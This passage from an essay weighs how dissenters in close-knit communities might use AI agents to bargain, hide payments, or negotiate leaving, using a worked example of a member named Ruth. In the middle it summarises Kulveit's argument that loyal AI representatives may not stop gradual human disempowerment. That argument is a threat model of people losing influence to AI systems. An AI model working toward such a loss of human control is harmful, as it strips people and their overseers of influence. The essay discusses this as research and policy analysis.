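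Money is easier to hide. An escrow agent could collect payments for Daniel's legal clinic and sign the contract in its own name, so the builder never learns who paid. But the agent might keep a list of contributors, which the community could demand or steal. The law can protect such lists. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the civil rights organisation's membership list, after the organisation presented evidence that members whose names became known had lost jobs and faced threats. That decision restrained a state government, so dissenters would need a similar rule against private leaders, or a system that never creates the list.

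Dissenters may therefore have to choose between a secret vote, which protects them but commits nobody to anything, and a bargain, which can achieve more but exposes them. The choice is hardest for a small group. If the only 10 supporters of P in C make a deal together, anyone who discovers one name could find the other nine.

### One dissenter against a stronger organisation

Secrecy doesn't help a dissenter who has to negotiate with her own community, because the community already knows who she is. Ruth might have to do this if she wanted to leave and needed to settle who keeps her house. Her agent would then negotiate alone against the community's agent.

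In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, Kulveit (2025) argued that giving everyone a loyal AI representative may not prevent gradual disempowerment. In this scenario, people slowly lose influence as AI systems take over work that now depends on humans. Companies and states will presumably have representatives too, and can buy more computing power for theirs, so an individual's agent may lose. Today, even a large company depends on human brains when it goes to court, so an individual can sometimes outsmart it. Kulveit expects this to become much harder if one side has a cheap model and the other has the best available.

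He adds that organisations would have an advantage even if their agents were no more capable than those of individuals. A company's many agents can share information and follow one plan, while individuals' agents serve people with different goals and may fail to cooperate.

Kulveit presents this as a bet. He says there is no good theory of how differences in cognitive power affect bargaining, and that his group had to cut its experiments to almost nothing for lack of funds. He also thinks individual representatives would help somewhat. Anthis and colleagues found that some models had more influence than others, which supports his concern, although none of their agents faced an organisation alone.

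In the exit model, Ruth's life inside is worth 8 and her floor is 3. If equally capable agents would settle halfway, she would get 5.5. If the community's agent works out her floor, it can hold her to 3, so having the weaker agent leaves her 2.5 worse off. The community's agent may also have negotiated with everyone who left before her and know what each accepted, while Ruth is negotiating for the first time. Former members' agents could share their terms with hers, unless the community made those members sign confidentiality clauses. A ban on those clauses would probably help her more than a slightly more capable agent.

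The gap varies by community. A large church with property and investments could spend far more than Ruth on computing power. Community A has only 100 members, and its agent may run on the same commercial model as hers. If the 80 dissenters in A and B pay for one strong agent to handle each departure, they can nearly match A's budget, though they must first agree on how it should negotiate.

Kulveit's remedy is something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. This is close to Okin's position, and Kukathas's warning applies to it, since leaders with influence over the government could turn such a state against dissenters. A narrower measure would be to use public funds to pay for an agent for Ruth as capable as her community's, much as legal aid pays for a lawyer. Officials would then have no say over what the community believes, but they would need to know how much it spends on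 its own agent, and its leaders may refuse to tell them.
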